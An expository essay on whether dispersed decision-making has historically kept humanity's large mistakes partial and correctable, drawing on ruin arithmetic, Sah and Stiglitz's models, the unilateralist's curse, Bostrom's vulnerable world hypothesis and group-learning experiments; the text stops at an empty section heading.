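# Decentralized action as a historical brake on irreversible civilizational mistakes

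## The claim and the four conditions it depends on

Human societies have made mistakes large enough to destroy whole peoples, including famines, wars and failed empires, but none has destroyed humanity or left it permanently unable to recover. One explanation is decentralized action, in which many decision-makers choose for themselves and none can impose its choice on all the others. Governments, firms, villages and households have acted this way for nearly all of history. When one chose badly, others had usually chosen differently, and they could watch, keep their distance and sometimes help. The brake hypothesis is the claim that this dispersal of decisions has kept humanity's large mistakes partial and correctable.

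The claim has two parts. The first is that no actor had enough reach, meaning the share of humanity that one decision affects, to commit everybody. The second is that separate actors rarely coordinated by agreeing to run the same dangerous experiment at the same time. Neither part implies the other, because independent rulers can still persuade one another into a common error, and a ruler of the whole world might be too cautious to gamble. The hypothesis is also causal. It requires that the same mistakes would have gone further or lasted longer with fewer people deciding, in addition to authority being dispersed and mistakes staying partial.

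### What counts as irreversible

An irreversible civilizational mistake is an error that affects all or nearly all of humanity and that nobody can later undo. Human extinction would qualify, as would some forms of lock-in, a state of affairs so stable that later generations cannot change it, such as a worldwide tyranny with no rivals left. The financial crash of 2008 spread around the world but does not qualify, because the world economy recovered. The loss of a local crop variety may be permanent, but it affects too few people. A famine's deaths are also permanent, but the famine is not irreversible in this sense if humanity as a whole can still change course.

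The case for treating total loss as a class of its own comes from the mathematics of gambling and insurance, where "ruin" means a loss that leaves the player unable to continue. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) apply the idea to humanity. They argue that destroying everything is more than ten times as bad as destroying a tenth, because total destruction also removes the future in which anyone could recover. They also give ruin an infinite cost, so that no finite benefit can justify a real chance of it. That premise is hard to apply in practice. They exempt risks that are practically zero, so the results depend heavily on where one draws that line. The brake hypothesis needs only the weaker claim that if a tenth of the world is ruined, the rest can help it in ways that would be impossible if the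 whole world were ruined.

The same mathematics shows why the claim requires coordinated experiments to be rare. A one-in-ten-thousand chance of ruin may look acceptable once, but over ten thousand independent trials the probability of ruin is about 63%. A civilization can therefore stay safe from gambles that involve everybody either by limiting the reach of each one or by making very few of them.

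### Authority, independence and variety

People often conflate dispersed authority, independent errors and variety of outcomes when they discuss decentralization. Authority is dispersed when many actors have the right and the power to decide. Errors are independent when their causes are unrelated, so that one actor's mistake does not make another's more likely. Outcomes vary when the actors end up doing different things.

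Any of these can exist without the others. Ten free farmers may all buy the same seed because the same merchant recommends it, so authority is fully dispersed but there is no variety. The result is a monoculture, the near-universal use of one crop variety, technology, model or practice, whoever chose it. But a single ministry can create variety by ordering ten different seeds for ten districts. Ten different crops irrigated from one river will fail together when the river dries up. Engineers call that a common-cause failure, in which many units fail at once because they share a weakness or a source of information.

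In a classic 1961 statement on local government, quoted by the political scientist McGinnis, Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren described "polycentric" systems as having many formally independent centres of decision. Whether the centres function independently, they wrote, has to be found out case by case. The philosopher David Hume had given a historical example two centuries earlier. Medieval Europe had many rulers, but in Hume's account the Catholic Church amounted to one large state spread across all of them, and its schools admitted only Aristotle's philosophy. The number of kingdoms was therefore a poor guide to the number of independent opinions.

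### The four conditions

Dispersed authority limits damage only when four further things are true:

1. Each decision has limited reach.
2. Errors are independent.
3. Failure shows in time, before most others have made the same choice.
4. The others remain free to change course, and able to.

Suppose ten neighbouring regions are each considering replacing their old way of farming with a new one, and any new method has a one-in-ten chance of ruining the soil for a century. If a single ministry picks one method for all ten regions, the chance that they all starve is one in ten. If each region picks its own method and the risks are independent, the chance that they all starve is one in ten billion.

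Elinor Ostrom, who won the Nobel Memorial Prize in economics for work on shared resources, made the same argument about fisheries in *Polycentricity, Complexity, and the Commons* (1997). She imagined a coast where every change of fishing rules has a one-in-ten chance of failing, and compared one regulator with three "genuinely independent" ones. The printed text puts the chance of failure along the whole coast at 1 in 100 with three regulators, but that is the figure for two. The correct figure for three, 1 in 1,000, strengthens her argument.

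Dispersal does not reduce the expected amount of failure. On average, one region in ten loses its soil whether the regions make one shared choice or ten separate ones. Separate choices raise the chance that at least one region fails from 10% to about 65%, but they nearly eliminate the chance that all ten fail. This is better if losing all ten regions is more than ten times as bad as losing one, and if the surviving regions can make use of having survived.

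One condition fails if the new method relies on a plant that spreads by itself across every border, because each region's decision then affects all ten. Any of the ten can ruin everyone, so dispersal makes things worse, and the 65% becomes the probability of general disaster. This is close to the unilateralist's curse, in which any one of many actors can take a step that affects all, so the decision falls to whoever most overestimates its benefits. Ostrom's list of the limits of local control includes a milder version of this problem. When a resource is larger than any one group's territory, a group gains little by restraining itself if its neighbours do not. Ostrom therefore preferred several layers of authority at different scales, with larger bodies to call on when small ones fail.

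Independence is the easiest condition to lose without anyone noticing. Suppose all ten regions freely choose the method that a popular almanac recommends. The chance of total failure goes back to one in ten, the chance that the almanac's method is ruinous, even though nobody has seized power or moved a border. Taleb and colleagues argue that many small, unrelated shocks tend to average out, but when the parts of a system depend on one another, the shocks reinforce each other and a single event can dominate the total.

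Regions can learn from one another's mistakes only if the harm from a method appears before they have all copied it. Suppose a new farming method gives large harvests for twenty years and then kills the soil. Regions that started with ten different methods will all have switched to the most productive one by year five, so none will be left for comparison when the soil fails. Taleb and colleagues use this difference in timing to separate traditional plant breeding, in which a harmful variety tends to die out locally before it spreads, from genetically engineered crops, which are planted everywhere within a few years. Their verdict on engineered crops is contested, but the point about timing does not depend on it. They also observe that stability can be misleading. From the 1980s onward, economic data looked so stable that economists spoke of a "great moderation", while financial firms were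 growing steadily more dependent on one another.

Freedom to change course requires both legal permission and practical means. The nine surviving regions must be allowed to refuse the bad method, and they must still have the old seed and people who remember how to use it. A region that has sold its ploughs can't return to the old method, even if the law allows it. The ruined region also needs neighbours with something to spare. Once every region has given up the alternatives, an error can persist even after everyone recognizes it.

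### The main rival explanation

A simpler explanation for why the great mistakes stayed partial is that earlier societies lacked the power to do global harm, however they were organized. An ancient emperor who ruled every living person could have caused enormous misery, but he could not have poisoned the atmosphere or released an engineered disease. On this view, power was dispersed throughout history, but its dispersal did little to limit the damage.

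A decision may have limited reach because other people hold authority elsewhere, or because tools are weak and news travels slowly. These explanations overlap, and for most of the past they predict the same record, so a long list of limited disasters is not evidence for one over the other. Taleb and colleagues add that oceans, deserts and mountains used to stop shocks from spreading, and that modern transport and finance have removed much of that protection.

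The two accounts have different implications for a world with stronger tools. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, describes deeper understanding as a source of technologies that give people ever more power both to improve the world and to damage it. If people's weakness was the protection, it is fading, and keeping authority dispersed will not replace it. Dispersal might even add to the danger, since more actors would hold dangerous means. If dispersal was the protection, the main danger is concentrating authority. The informative cases are the few in which someone held a power that might have harmed everyone, as the governments that first tested nuclear weapons may have done.

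### From divided Europe to AI

Ko, Koyama and Sng's *Unified China and Divided Europe* (2018) traces the wider argument, that Europe gained from its political division, to Montesquieu. In *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748), he held that Europe's geography produced states of moderate size, in which rule by law could last, while Asia's wide plains favoured great empires and despotism. Hume's essay on the arts and sciences, published six years earlier, is closer to the brake hypothesis because it is about error. Hume argued that rival states examine each other's ideas severely, so that a fashionable mistake "readily receives a check in some state or other" (reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Hume on the Rise And Progress of the Arts And Sciences*, 2022). His example was Descartes's philosophy, which the French admired until foreigners found its weak points. Gibbon applied similar reasoning to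 rulers in *General Observations on the Fall of the Roman Empire in the West*. He wrote that the happiness of a hundred million Romans had depended on one or two men, "perhaps children", whereas a Europe of many states had more chances of an able ruler somewhere. He added that if invaders overran even that Europe, ten thousand ships could carry the survivors to America. Other writers of the period stressed the freedom to leave. AdamSmithWorks' *Institutional Competition and the Scottish Enlightenment* (2020) distinguishes Hume's mechanism, in which states learn by comparison with rivals, from Adam Smith's, in which owners of capital move it out of a country that taxes them oppressively.

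These writers were mostly explaining liberty, learning and prosperity, as are the modern historians who follow them. Diamond, for example, says in *How to Get Rich* that a single emperor's order ended ocean-going shipbuilding in all of China. Evidence about growth does not automatically apply to avoiding catastrophe. Recent writers on AI address catastrophe more directly. Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) lists concentration of power among a few humans and loss of control over AI among the ways things could go wrong. Dai, in *Wei Dai's Shortform*, suspects that the economics of artificial general intelligence, AI able to do most of what people can do, may favour such concentration and allow no good remedy. The economist Robin Hanson, in Overcoming Bias' *Beware Competent World Govt*, fears a world government that works well but has bad goals. Vitalik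 Buterin, in *d/acc* (2025), wants decentralized, democratic and defensive technologies to advance first. All four arguments are about the future, so they do not test the historical claim.

### What each kind of evidence can show

A formal model lets us calculate exactly when extra deciders reduce damage and when they add to it, but only under assumptions that may not have held in history. Laboratory experiments use real people instead of equations. The experimenter controls who sees whose answers and how soon, so a difference between groups has a known cause, but the groups are small and the stakes are low.

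Statistical comparisons of states, by contrast, involve real stakes and centuries of records, but the cases are few and their causes are hard to separate. Ko and colleagues warn that the mechanism they study was not the only one at work in China and Europe. Case histories of crops, technologies and pandemics can trace a single error in more detail, showing who adopted it, who held out, when the harm became visible, and whether the holdouts stopped it. But they are prone to selection bias, because writers choose famous disasters and nobody could have written the history of a mistake that left no survivors. For that reason, Taleb and colleagues do not count survival so far as evidence that there is no risk of ruin.

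Cases in which one government or project took a risk for everyone bear directly on the rival explanation, because the government or project had, or seemed to have, the power to do global harm. The evidence on AI itself comes from measurements and scenario studies. Measurements of how similar current systems are, and of how few firms supply them, help assess whether errors are still independent. Scenario studies describe ways authority could become concentrated, but they are better at identifying these than at estimating how likely they are.

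## Models of when many deciders limit damage and when they add to it

The ten farming regions, each with a 10% risk of ruin, lose as much on average as they would under a single ministry, but the distribution of losses differs because each region chooses independently and the harm stays local. The most likely result is one ruined region (39%), followed by none (35%) and two (19%). Six or more are ruined in only about one in 6,800 trials.

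If the harm crosses every border, one region's error ruins everyone. The chance that no region errs is 35%, so the risk of general ruin is 65%, compared with 10% under the ministry.

Copying moves both results closer to the ministry's. Suppose there is a 30% chance that all ten regions follow one adviser and a 70% chance that they choose separately. With local harm, the chance of total ruin is 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.1¹⁰, or about 3%, which is 300 million times the chance if the regions always chose independently. Adding regions barely reduces this risk, which is 3.7% with two regions and 3.0% with a thousand. With harm that spreads, copying lowers the risk, because ten regions that follow one adviser take one risk instead of ten.

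| | One decider | Ten independent deciders | Ten deciders, 30% chance that all copy one choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share ruined, local harm | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Chance that all are ruined, local harm | 10% | 1 in 10 billion | 3% |
| Chance that all are ruined, harm that spreads | 10% | 65% | 49% |

### Permission and veto

In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, the economists Sah and Stiglitz (1984) compared two ways of combining two evaluators' verdicts on a project. In a hierarchy, the project goes ahead only if both approve it, while in a polyarchy either can launch it alone. If each evaluator approves the project with probability p, independently of the other, the hierarchy accepts it with probability p². The polyarchy rejects it only when both evaluators do, so it accepts with probability 1 − (1 − p)², or p(2 − p).

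Requiring evaluators to agree keeps out more bad projects but also rejects more good ones. Suppose two evaluators, judging independently, each approve 10% of ruinous projects and 80% of good ones. A hierarchy, in which both must approve a project, lets through 1% of the ruinous projects and 64% of the good ones, while a polyarchy, in which one approval is enough, lets through 19% and 96%.

In *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, Sah and Stiglitz (1985) worked out when that price is worth paying. Subtracting p² from p(2 − p) leaves 2p(1 − p), which is the chance that the two evaluators disagree. The arrangements therefore differ only in what happens to split decisions. Suppose a fraction a of all projects are good, a good project gains G, and a bad one loses L. The polyarchy does better when

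a × G × p₁(1 − p₁) > (1 − a) × L × p₂(1 − p₂),

where p₁ is the chance that an evaluator approves a good project and p₂ the chance that an evaluator approves a bad one. With the figures above, and equal numbers of good and bad projects, the polyarchy wins as long as a bad project costs less than about 1.8 times what a good one earns. Many ordinary investments pass that test, and Sah and Stiglitz thought the conditions that favour polyarchy the more plausible ones. A project that could ruin everybody fails it by a wide margin. They also noted that the case for hierarchy may be stronger when one organization's decision affects others.

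This kind of hierarchy requires two people to agree, so it is not a dictatorship. A world in which every government could block a dangerous experiment would count as a hierarchy in this algebra, though few people would call it centralized. Decentralization can mean that many actors can start something or that many can stop it, and these arrangements have opposite effects on the two kinds of error. When harm stays local, all ten regions are ruined only if all ten choose badly. This protects against total ruin as a universal veto would, but without requiring anyone to ask permission.

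Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, extended the model to n evaluators of whom at least k must approve. The chance of acceptance is the sum, for every j from k to n, of C(n, j) pʲ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, where C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j evaluators out of n. Ten evaluators with the same abilities as before would produce these results:

| Rule | Good projects approved | Ruinous projects approved |
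|---|---|---|
| One evaluator decides | 80% | 10% |
| Any one of ten can approve | almost 100% | 65% |
| All ten must approve | 11% | 1 in 10 billion |
| At least six of ten must approve | 97% | 1 in 6,800 |
| Any of five pairs can approve, if both members agree | 99% | 5% |

The five pairs are an example of what Sah and Stiglitz call a polyarchy of hierarchies, which they liken loosely to a market economy, where many firms compete and each has its own internal checks. This arrangement is less likely than a lone evaluator to accept a bad project or reject a good one. Adding enough such layers would make screening perfect, and only the cost of reviewing prevents this. Sah and Stiglitz also proved that a simple majority is the best rule for a committee when both kinds of error are equally likely and the average unscreened project breaks even. When bad projects cause heavier losses, the best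 rule requires more approvals.

All these figures assume that the evaluators judge independently. If there is a 30% chance that all ten repeat one person's opinion, the six-of-ten rule approves 3% of ruinous projects instead of one in 6,800.

Vetoes can do harm even when safety is the only goal. If all ten evaluators must agree, they reject nearly nine in ten good projects, and those projects can include a treaty to restrain a dangerous technology. Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*, suspects that vetoes are particularly harmful to unfamiliar ideas, because even experts struggle to explain these to one another. Almost every major office-equipment company failed to see a market for photocopying, and Xerox was the exception. Two economics journals rejected Fischer Black and Myron Scholes's paper on pricing financial options, now a classic, before one of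 them changed its mind. Either idea might have been lost if there had been only one such company or journal. Sah adds that inventors who expect a veto will stop proposing unusual things, so the loss may not appear in any list of rejected projects.

### Who appoints the deciders

Centralization also affects the quality of the people in charge. In the model in Sah and Stiglitz (1991), *The Quality of Managers in Centralized Versus Decentralized Organizations*, good managers usually pick good successors and bad managers do so less often. In a centralized organization one boss appoints the next boss and all the subordinates, while in a decentralized one each manager appoints only their own successor.

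Suppose good managers choose a good successor 95% of the time and bad managers 45% of the time. In the long run, 10% of managers are bad, whether each manager appoints one successor or one boss appoints them all. If ten managers each appoint one successor, all ten are good 35% of the time and all ten are bad once in ten billion times. If one boss appoints all ten, they are all good 54% of the time and all bad about once in 4,000 times. Sah and Stiglitz prove that, in general, centralization leaves the average number of good managers unchanged but makes it vary more, so uniformly good and uniformly bad leadership both become more common. This happens because managers appointed by the same boss tend to be good or bad together.

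Sah applies similar reasoning to governments. A society with one ruler is like a fortune controlled by one investment manager, and its results vary more than they would if many people each controlled a part. This variation matters most if societies take a very long time to recover once their wealth and institutions fall below a certain level, since one bad dictator may push a society below it.

Defenders of centralized rule have long argued that society will choose its decision-makers more carefully when more depends on a few of them, which is why imperial China ran examinations for its officials. Sah replies that candidates learn to pass the test, and that the qualities a society needs change faster than its ways of selecting for them. The defenders' argument is stronger when the regions that would otherwise decide are less independent of each other. A single ruler would need an error rate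 of one in ten billion to match ten independent regions, and no examination could select rulers that reliably, but an error rate of 3% would be enough if the regions had a 30% chance of copying.

### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) derives the 65% risk from honest errors of judgement by actors who all mean well. Each of N actors can take a step that affects everybody. The step's true value, V, is negative if it does more harm than good. Each actor sees V plus a random error d and goes ahead if the total is positive. When V is negative, an actor goes ahead only if d is greater than −V, which has probability p = 1 − F(−V), where F(x) is the chance that the error is below x. The chance that at least one actor goes ahead is then 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

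If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and the true value is −1, a lone actor goes ahead wrongly 16% of the time. With four actors, the chance that at least one does so is about 50%. The ten regions correspond to a slightly worse step, with a value of −1.28, for which each actor errs 10% of the time and at least one of the ten errs 65% of the time. As a group grows, the average of its members' independent estimates gets closer to the true value, but the highest estimate moves further above it, and here the outcome depends on the highest estimate. Economists call the same problem in auctions the winner's curse, because the bidder who most overestimates an object's value wins and pays for it.

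An actor who understands this should demand stronger evidence before acting. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the threshold for a case in which true values vary around zero as widely as the errors in actors' estimates. A lone actor should act on any positive estimate, but with two actors, each should wait for an estimate above 0.54, and with four, above 1. Sah similarly concludes that an evaluator in a polyarchy should be stricter than one in a hierarchy, because nobody will review an approval and because other evaluators have already rejected some of the projects.

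Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which someone acting for the common good in such a situation should become less willing to act alone, enough that the group as a whole is no longer biased towards action. Actors can share what they know, discount their own optimism, or follow the group's decision while keeping their own opinion. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, would cut the ten regions' risk from 65% to 10%. A majority vote would cut it to one in 6,800 if the regions' errors were independent.

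Deciding who should vote is harder. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the actors able to take a step may be those who liked the idea enough to prepare for it, while the sceptics never built the means. A vote among only those able to act would then lean towards action. Including a country that plans to go ahead whatever the result also seems unfair to those who agree to be bound by it.

The curse also works in reverse when any one actor can block a step. The actor with the most pessimistic estimate then determines the outcome, and the group acts too rarely. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where each of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. Some vetoes reflect national interest, but the model implies that there would be too many vetoes even if all five members cared only about the common good.

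### Objections from history

Bostrom and colleagues concede that their principle might not have improved the past. Much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whose contemporaries disapproved. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American policy in Vietnam, although most people with access to them presumably thought that was wrong. In an earlier draft, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas more bluntly called it "embarrassing" that the principle seemed to require Galileo to obey the Church.

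They offer several possible explanations. People may remember the mavericks who succeeded and forget those who did harm. Past societies may also have been so deferential that a bias towards acting alone happened to offset this, in which case the principle would have been harmful then and could be useful now. The 2013 draft also considers luck. A long run of wins is normally strong evidence that a gambler's strategy is sound, but if the bets are correlated, the run may amount to a single lucky bet, in this case on science and innovation. This weakens any argument from humanity's survival so far. Thousands of harmless inventions are poor evidence of safety if they were all harmless for the same reason, for example because very powerful explosives happen to be hard to build.

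*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a post on the forum LessWrong, takes the concession further. It argues that tribal loyalty, punishment of dissenters and the difficulty of finding better methods already hold people back, so a general rule of conformity would add another obstacle. Its heroes include Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands, and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be false. These examples support the claim that lone dissent is often good, but they provide little evidence about the risk of ruin. Semmelweis could have been wrong without endangering the world. Petrov declined to pass on an alarm, so his case favours requiring several approvals before anyone launches a missile.

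Readers of the post replied that technology is making irreversible global effects more likely, so a good past record is a poor guide. One reader also warned against judging a view only by how many people hold it. If 90% of people take their opinion from the same guru, their agreement counts for about as much as one opinion, and the 10% who disagree may be the better guide if they formed their views independently.

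Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the mathematics but thinks that existing institutions handle most cases. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials are meant to catch them. In Sah and Stiglitz's terms, drug development begins as a polyarchy, in which anyone can propose a molecule, and continues as a hierarchy, in which each stage can reject it. Armstrong therefore expects the curse to matter most for rare but extreme risks, poorly regulated activities and new technologies, and puts future AI in all three groups. This narrows the disagreement considerably, because the curse is most dangerous when nobody else can reject or reverse an action, and the mavericks whom critics admire mostly worked where others could.

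### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) asks what would happen if technology gave that kind of power to very many people. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

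Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing crimes, even ones that almost everyone condemns, and the world cannot reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary so widely that a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. Devastation here means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than 50% that lasts over a decade. Humanity could recover from that, so the bar is lower than for an irreversible civilizational mistake. Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question.

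The clearest example is "easy nukes", in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Suppose one person in a million wanted to use such a bomb, a share Bostrom thinks may be too low. If ten million people had the skill to make one, about ten would attack, and the chance that none did would be roughly one in 22,000. This is the unilateralist's curse with a very large number of potential actors and with malice instead of error. Persuading half of the would-be attackers to give up would still leave about five, so Bostrom thinks improving people's motives would offer little protection.

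Other vulnerabilities involve no malice. In a "safe first strike" world, whichever nuclear power attacked first would survive almost unharmed, so fear alone might push cautious governments into war. In a "worse global warming" world, each person's emissions do negligible damage but the total is devastating. The ten-region model fits these cases poorly because the actors all face the same incentive rather than making unrelated mistakes, and adding deciders doesn't weaken that common cause. Bostrom's last type is an accident that nobody foresees, such as a physics experiment that destroys the planet. By definition, even perfectly coordinated actors would have gone ahead with it, so coordination alone offers no protection.

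Bostrom argues that a general defence against such technologies would need extremely effective policing within states and strong global governance. He illustrates the policing with a "high-tech panopticon", in which everyone wears a device that records sound and video for computers to analyse. At $140 per person per year, it would cost less than 1% of world output. Bostrom also doubts that governments could wait for a clear warning, since such systems take years to build and a dangerous discovery could spread within days. But he gives no overall verdict in the paper, and he acknowledges that a world government would be a "single point of failure", because an ideology or interest group that captured it might never allow anyone to try an alternative.

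*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, centers on that admission and argues that such a government would probably raise the total risk. To police every invention for centuries, the government would have to stay in power, which would give it reasons to crush dissent and hold back any technology that might create rivals. It would also want nuclear weapons and powerful surveillance AI for itself. Its power would not guarantee good policy either. Few states tax carbon nationally, and most subsidize fossil fuels, although they could end those subsidies within their own borders.

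The essay notes that states committed many of history's worst mass killings, including the Khmer Rouge's murder of nearly a fifth of Cambodia's people. These cases do not show how likely a world government would be to do the same, and the essay gives no estimate. But the Khmer Rouge fell when neighbouring Vietnam invaded, and a world government would have no neighbours that could intervene in this way.

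The essay proposes faster and broader invention as an alternative to control. If an urn holds one black ball, the danger, and one white ball, its antidote, someone who draws one ball at a time has an even chance of drawing the black ball first, while someone who draws both together is safe. The argument works only if every danger has an antidote, and it equates inventing a remedy with having it in use. A vaccine that exists only in a laboratory protects nobody, and a self-spreading organism may do its damage before factories can make enough doses.

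The two sides disagree less than they first appear to. A commenter on the essay pointed out that Bostrom claims only to have found one strong reason for more control, to be weighed against others. The essay's author partly agreed, and had already accepted in the essay that moderate measures, such as monitoring nuclear technology, could reduce risk. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts the premise that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable in this way.

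### Reach and correlation

Most of this disagreement depends on how many ruinous choices would affect everyone. Let s be the share of the ten regions' ruinous choices that spread across every border, while the rest stay local. The chance of general ruin from ten independent regions is then about 1 − (1 − 0.1s)¹⁰, which equals the ministry's 10% when s is a little over one in ten. Ten deciders are safer than one only if s is below this level. With two hundred deciders, the break-even share falls to about one in 190. Copying narrows the gap in risk between the two arrangements but does not change the break-even shares, because regions that all copy one choice carry the same risk as a ministry.

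A central authority can also create new dangers. If the ministry had a further 10% chance of turning into a permanent tyranny, its total risk would be 19%, and ten independent regions would be safer as long as fewer than about one in five ruinous choices could spread beyond the region that made them. Bostrom's critics and defenders could both accept this arithmetic but would disagree about which probabilities to use.

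Estimating a technology's reach means finding out how many people a failure could harm before distance, law or incompatible equipment stopped it from spreading.

Correlation is harder to estimate. In the ten-region example, the 30% chance of copying is also the statistical correlation between any two regions' errors. Copying at that rate raises the chance that two regions both fail from 1% to 3.7%. Detecting that difference would require observing many failures, and ruinous failures are too rare. Any estimate therefore has to come from smaller mistakes by the same actors, on the assumption that their large mistakes would have similar causes.

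## Laboratory experiments on groups that share information quickly or slowly

Regions that copy one another lose most of the protection of choosing separately, and copying is easiest when everyone can see how well the others are doing. Fast, complete communication might therefore lead a whole group to adopt the same inferior answer early.

### A simulation of copying

David Lazer and Allan Friedman set out the hypothesis in a 2007 computer simulation. Researchers in this field picture a problem as a landscape where each point is a possible solution and its height is the solution's quality. An easy problem has one hill, so anyone who keeps stepping upwards reaches the top. A hard problem has many hills of different heights, because a change that improves one part of a solution can make another worse. Someone who takes only upward steps may get stuck at the top of a lower hill.

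In Lazer and Friedman's simulation, each problem-solver copied a neighbour who had a better solution, and otherwise tried a small change to its own. Well-connected groups improved faster at first, but they settled on one kind of solution before anyone had explored the alternatives. Lazer and Friedman concluded that less connected networks preserve variety and can do better on complex problems, as He, Kuhlman and Deng (2026) recount in *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments*.

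The simulated problem-solvers copied by a fixed rule, but people might not. *Propagation of innovations in networked groups* (Mason, Jones and Goldstone, 2008) reports an early test with human groups, in which participants guessed numbers and saw their neighbours' guesses and scores. Members of a group tended to converge on similar answers even when a different answer was equally good. This did them no harm in the experiment, but it would be harmful in a problem where the alternative later turned out to matter.

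### Groups that spend time apart

In *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, Derex and Boyd (2016) asked 144 students in Montpellier to develop a remedy for an imaginary virus by mixing three ingredients at a time. Each student had 72 attempts. Two of the 56 possible starting mixtures unlocked a new ingredient, and each of the two opened a separate line of discovery, A or B, with better remedies at every step. To get beyond the third step, a player needed the third ingredient from each line.

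The students played in groups of six, with twelve groups in each condition. In the fully connected groups, everyone saw everyone else's remedies and scores after each attempt. The partly connected groups played as three isolated pairs for the first 36 attempts. After that, individual players visited other pairs for three attempts at a time.

Six of the fully connected groups found the third ingredient in line A and four found the one in line B, but none found both. Among the partly connected groups, eleven found the one in line A, eight found the one in line B, and seven found both. All seven then combined them. If how connected the groups were had made no difference, the chance of all seven successes falling among the partly connected groups would have been about 1 in 440.

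The fully connected groups had led early on but then stalled, reaching their best remedy after only 35 attempts on average. Players usually adopted a new ingredient within two attempts of its discovery, and once they had a refined remedy from one line, trying the other would lower their scores for a while.

Isolation did not guarantee variety. In three of the five partly connected groups that failed, all three pairs happened to follow the same line. In the other two, pairs on different lines converged after visitors showed them a better remedy. Derex and Boyd designed the game so that nobody could finish it without variety, and players could learn any discovery instantly. Small, isolated communities in the real world can lose skills altogether, so Derex and Boyd expect an intermediate level of contact to work best there.

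In *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence*, Bernstein, Shore and Lazer (2018) asked groups of three to work on the travelling salesperson problem, which means finding the shortest route through a set of points. Members saw one another's routes constantly, intermittently or never, depending on the group. Constant contact raised the average quality of the routes but lowered the quality of the best ones. Groups with intermittent contact found the shortest route about as often as groups without contact, and their average was close to that of groups in constant contact. Solutions improved most when people saw others' work after a period apart. Like constant contact, letting people save and reload their own best routes raised the average and reduced exploration. People can therefore narrow their search by returning to their own past successes as well as by copying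 other people's.

### A contrary result

Mason and Watts's *Collaborative learning in networks* (2012) reports 256 online experiments with groups of 16, in which the better-connected groups did better. Participants searched a map for the spot with the highest payoff. In each of fifteen rounds, they chose a point, learned its payoff and saw their neighbours' choices and payoffs. Everyone had three neighbours in all eight networks, so the networks differed only in how many steps separated members who were not neighbours. The average distance between two members ranged from 2.2 to 3.9 steps.

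Groups with shorter paths earned more, even on complex maps. He and colleagues reanalysed 232 of these games, in which the best spot paid 100 points. They found that payoffs were about 4.7 points lower for each extra step of average distance, a difference of roughly 8 points between the best- and worst-connected networks. The evidence is less firm than one might expect from 232 games, because they covered only eight networks. When He and colleagues treated each network as a single observation, a slope at least that steep would have arisen by chance about 8% of the time.

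Mason and Watts attributed the conflict between their results and Lazer and Friedman's simulation to how people copy. Their participants copied only partly and imprecisely, so information about good choices spread without bringing everyone to the same place. In the games that He and colleagues reanalysed, the average distance between two players' choices fell from 43 map units to 10 over the fifteen rounds, so some variety remained.

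### Estimates and central figures

Other experiments ask people to estimate a number, and a group does well if its members' errors cancel out. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, put factual questions to 144 people, who could revise their answers over five rounds. Some saw other people's average answer or all the individual answers, while a control group saw neither. Seeing other answers made the estimates more alike without making the group more accurate. The correct answer also ended up nearer the edge of the range of answers, which made the group a poorer guide for outsiders, and people grew more confident although they were no more accurate.

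This result was surprising because, as *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2014) points out, Rowe, Wright and McColl had found in 2005 that feedback in the form of statistics or arguments improved accuracy. *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds* (Becker, Brackbill and Centola, 2017) offered a way to reconcile such findings. The researchers randomly assigned people to a decentralized network, a centralized network or a control group, and asked them to estimate quantities such as the calories in food. Communication improved the group's estimate in decentralized networks and made it worse in centralized ones.

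A small example shows how both results can arise. Suppose four people guess the calories in a 100-calorie biscuit, and their first guesses are 100, 120, 160 and 180. Those who revise move halfway towards the figure they see.

| How they revise | New guesses | Group average |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody revises | 100, 120, 160, 180 | 140 |
| All move towards the group average | 120, 130, 150, 160 | 140 |
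| All except the most accurate person move towards the average | 100, 130, 150, 160 | 135 |
| The others move towards a central person who guessed 180 | 140, 150, 170, 180 | 160 |
| The others move towards a central person who guessed 100 | 100, 110, 130, 140 | 120 |

When all four revise equally, the average stays at 140 but the range no longer contains the truth, much as Lorenz and colleagues feared. The average improves if accurate people are harder to sway, which is how Becker and colleagues explain the improvement in their decentralized groups. With a central person, the group's estimate depends on who that person is. Its average across the four possible choices is still 140, but it varies much more, just as the quality of managers varies more when one boss appoints them all.

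Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants in total. They found that the effect of social influence depends on the combination of a network's centralization and the pattern of people's first estimates, so the same network can help on one question and harm on another.

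### Why the findings differ

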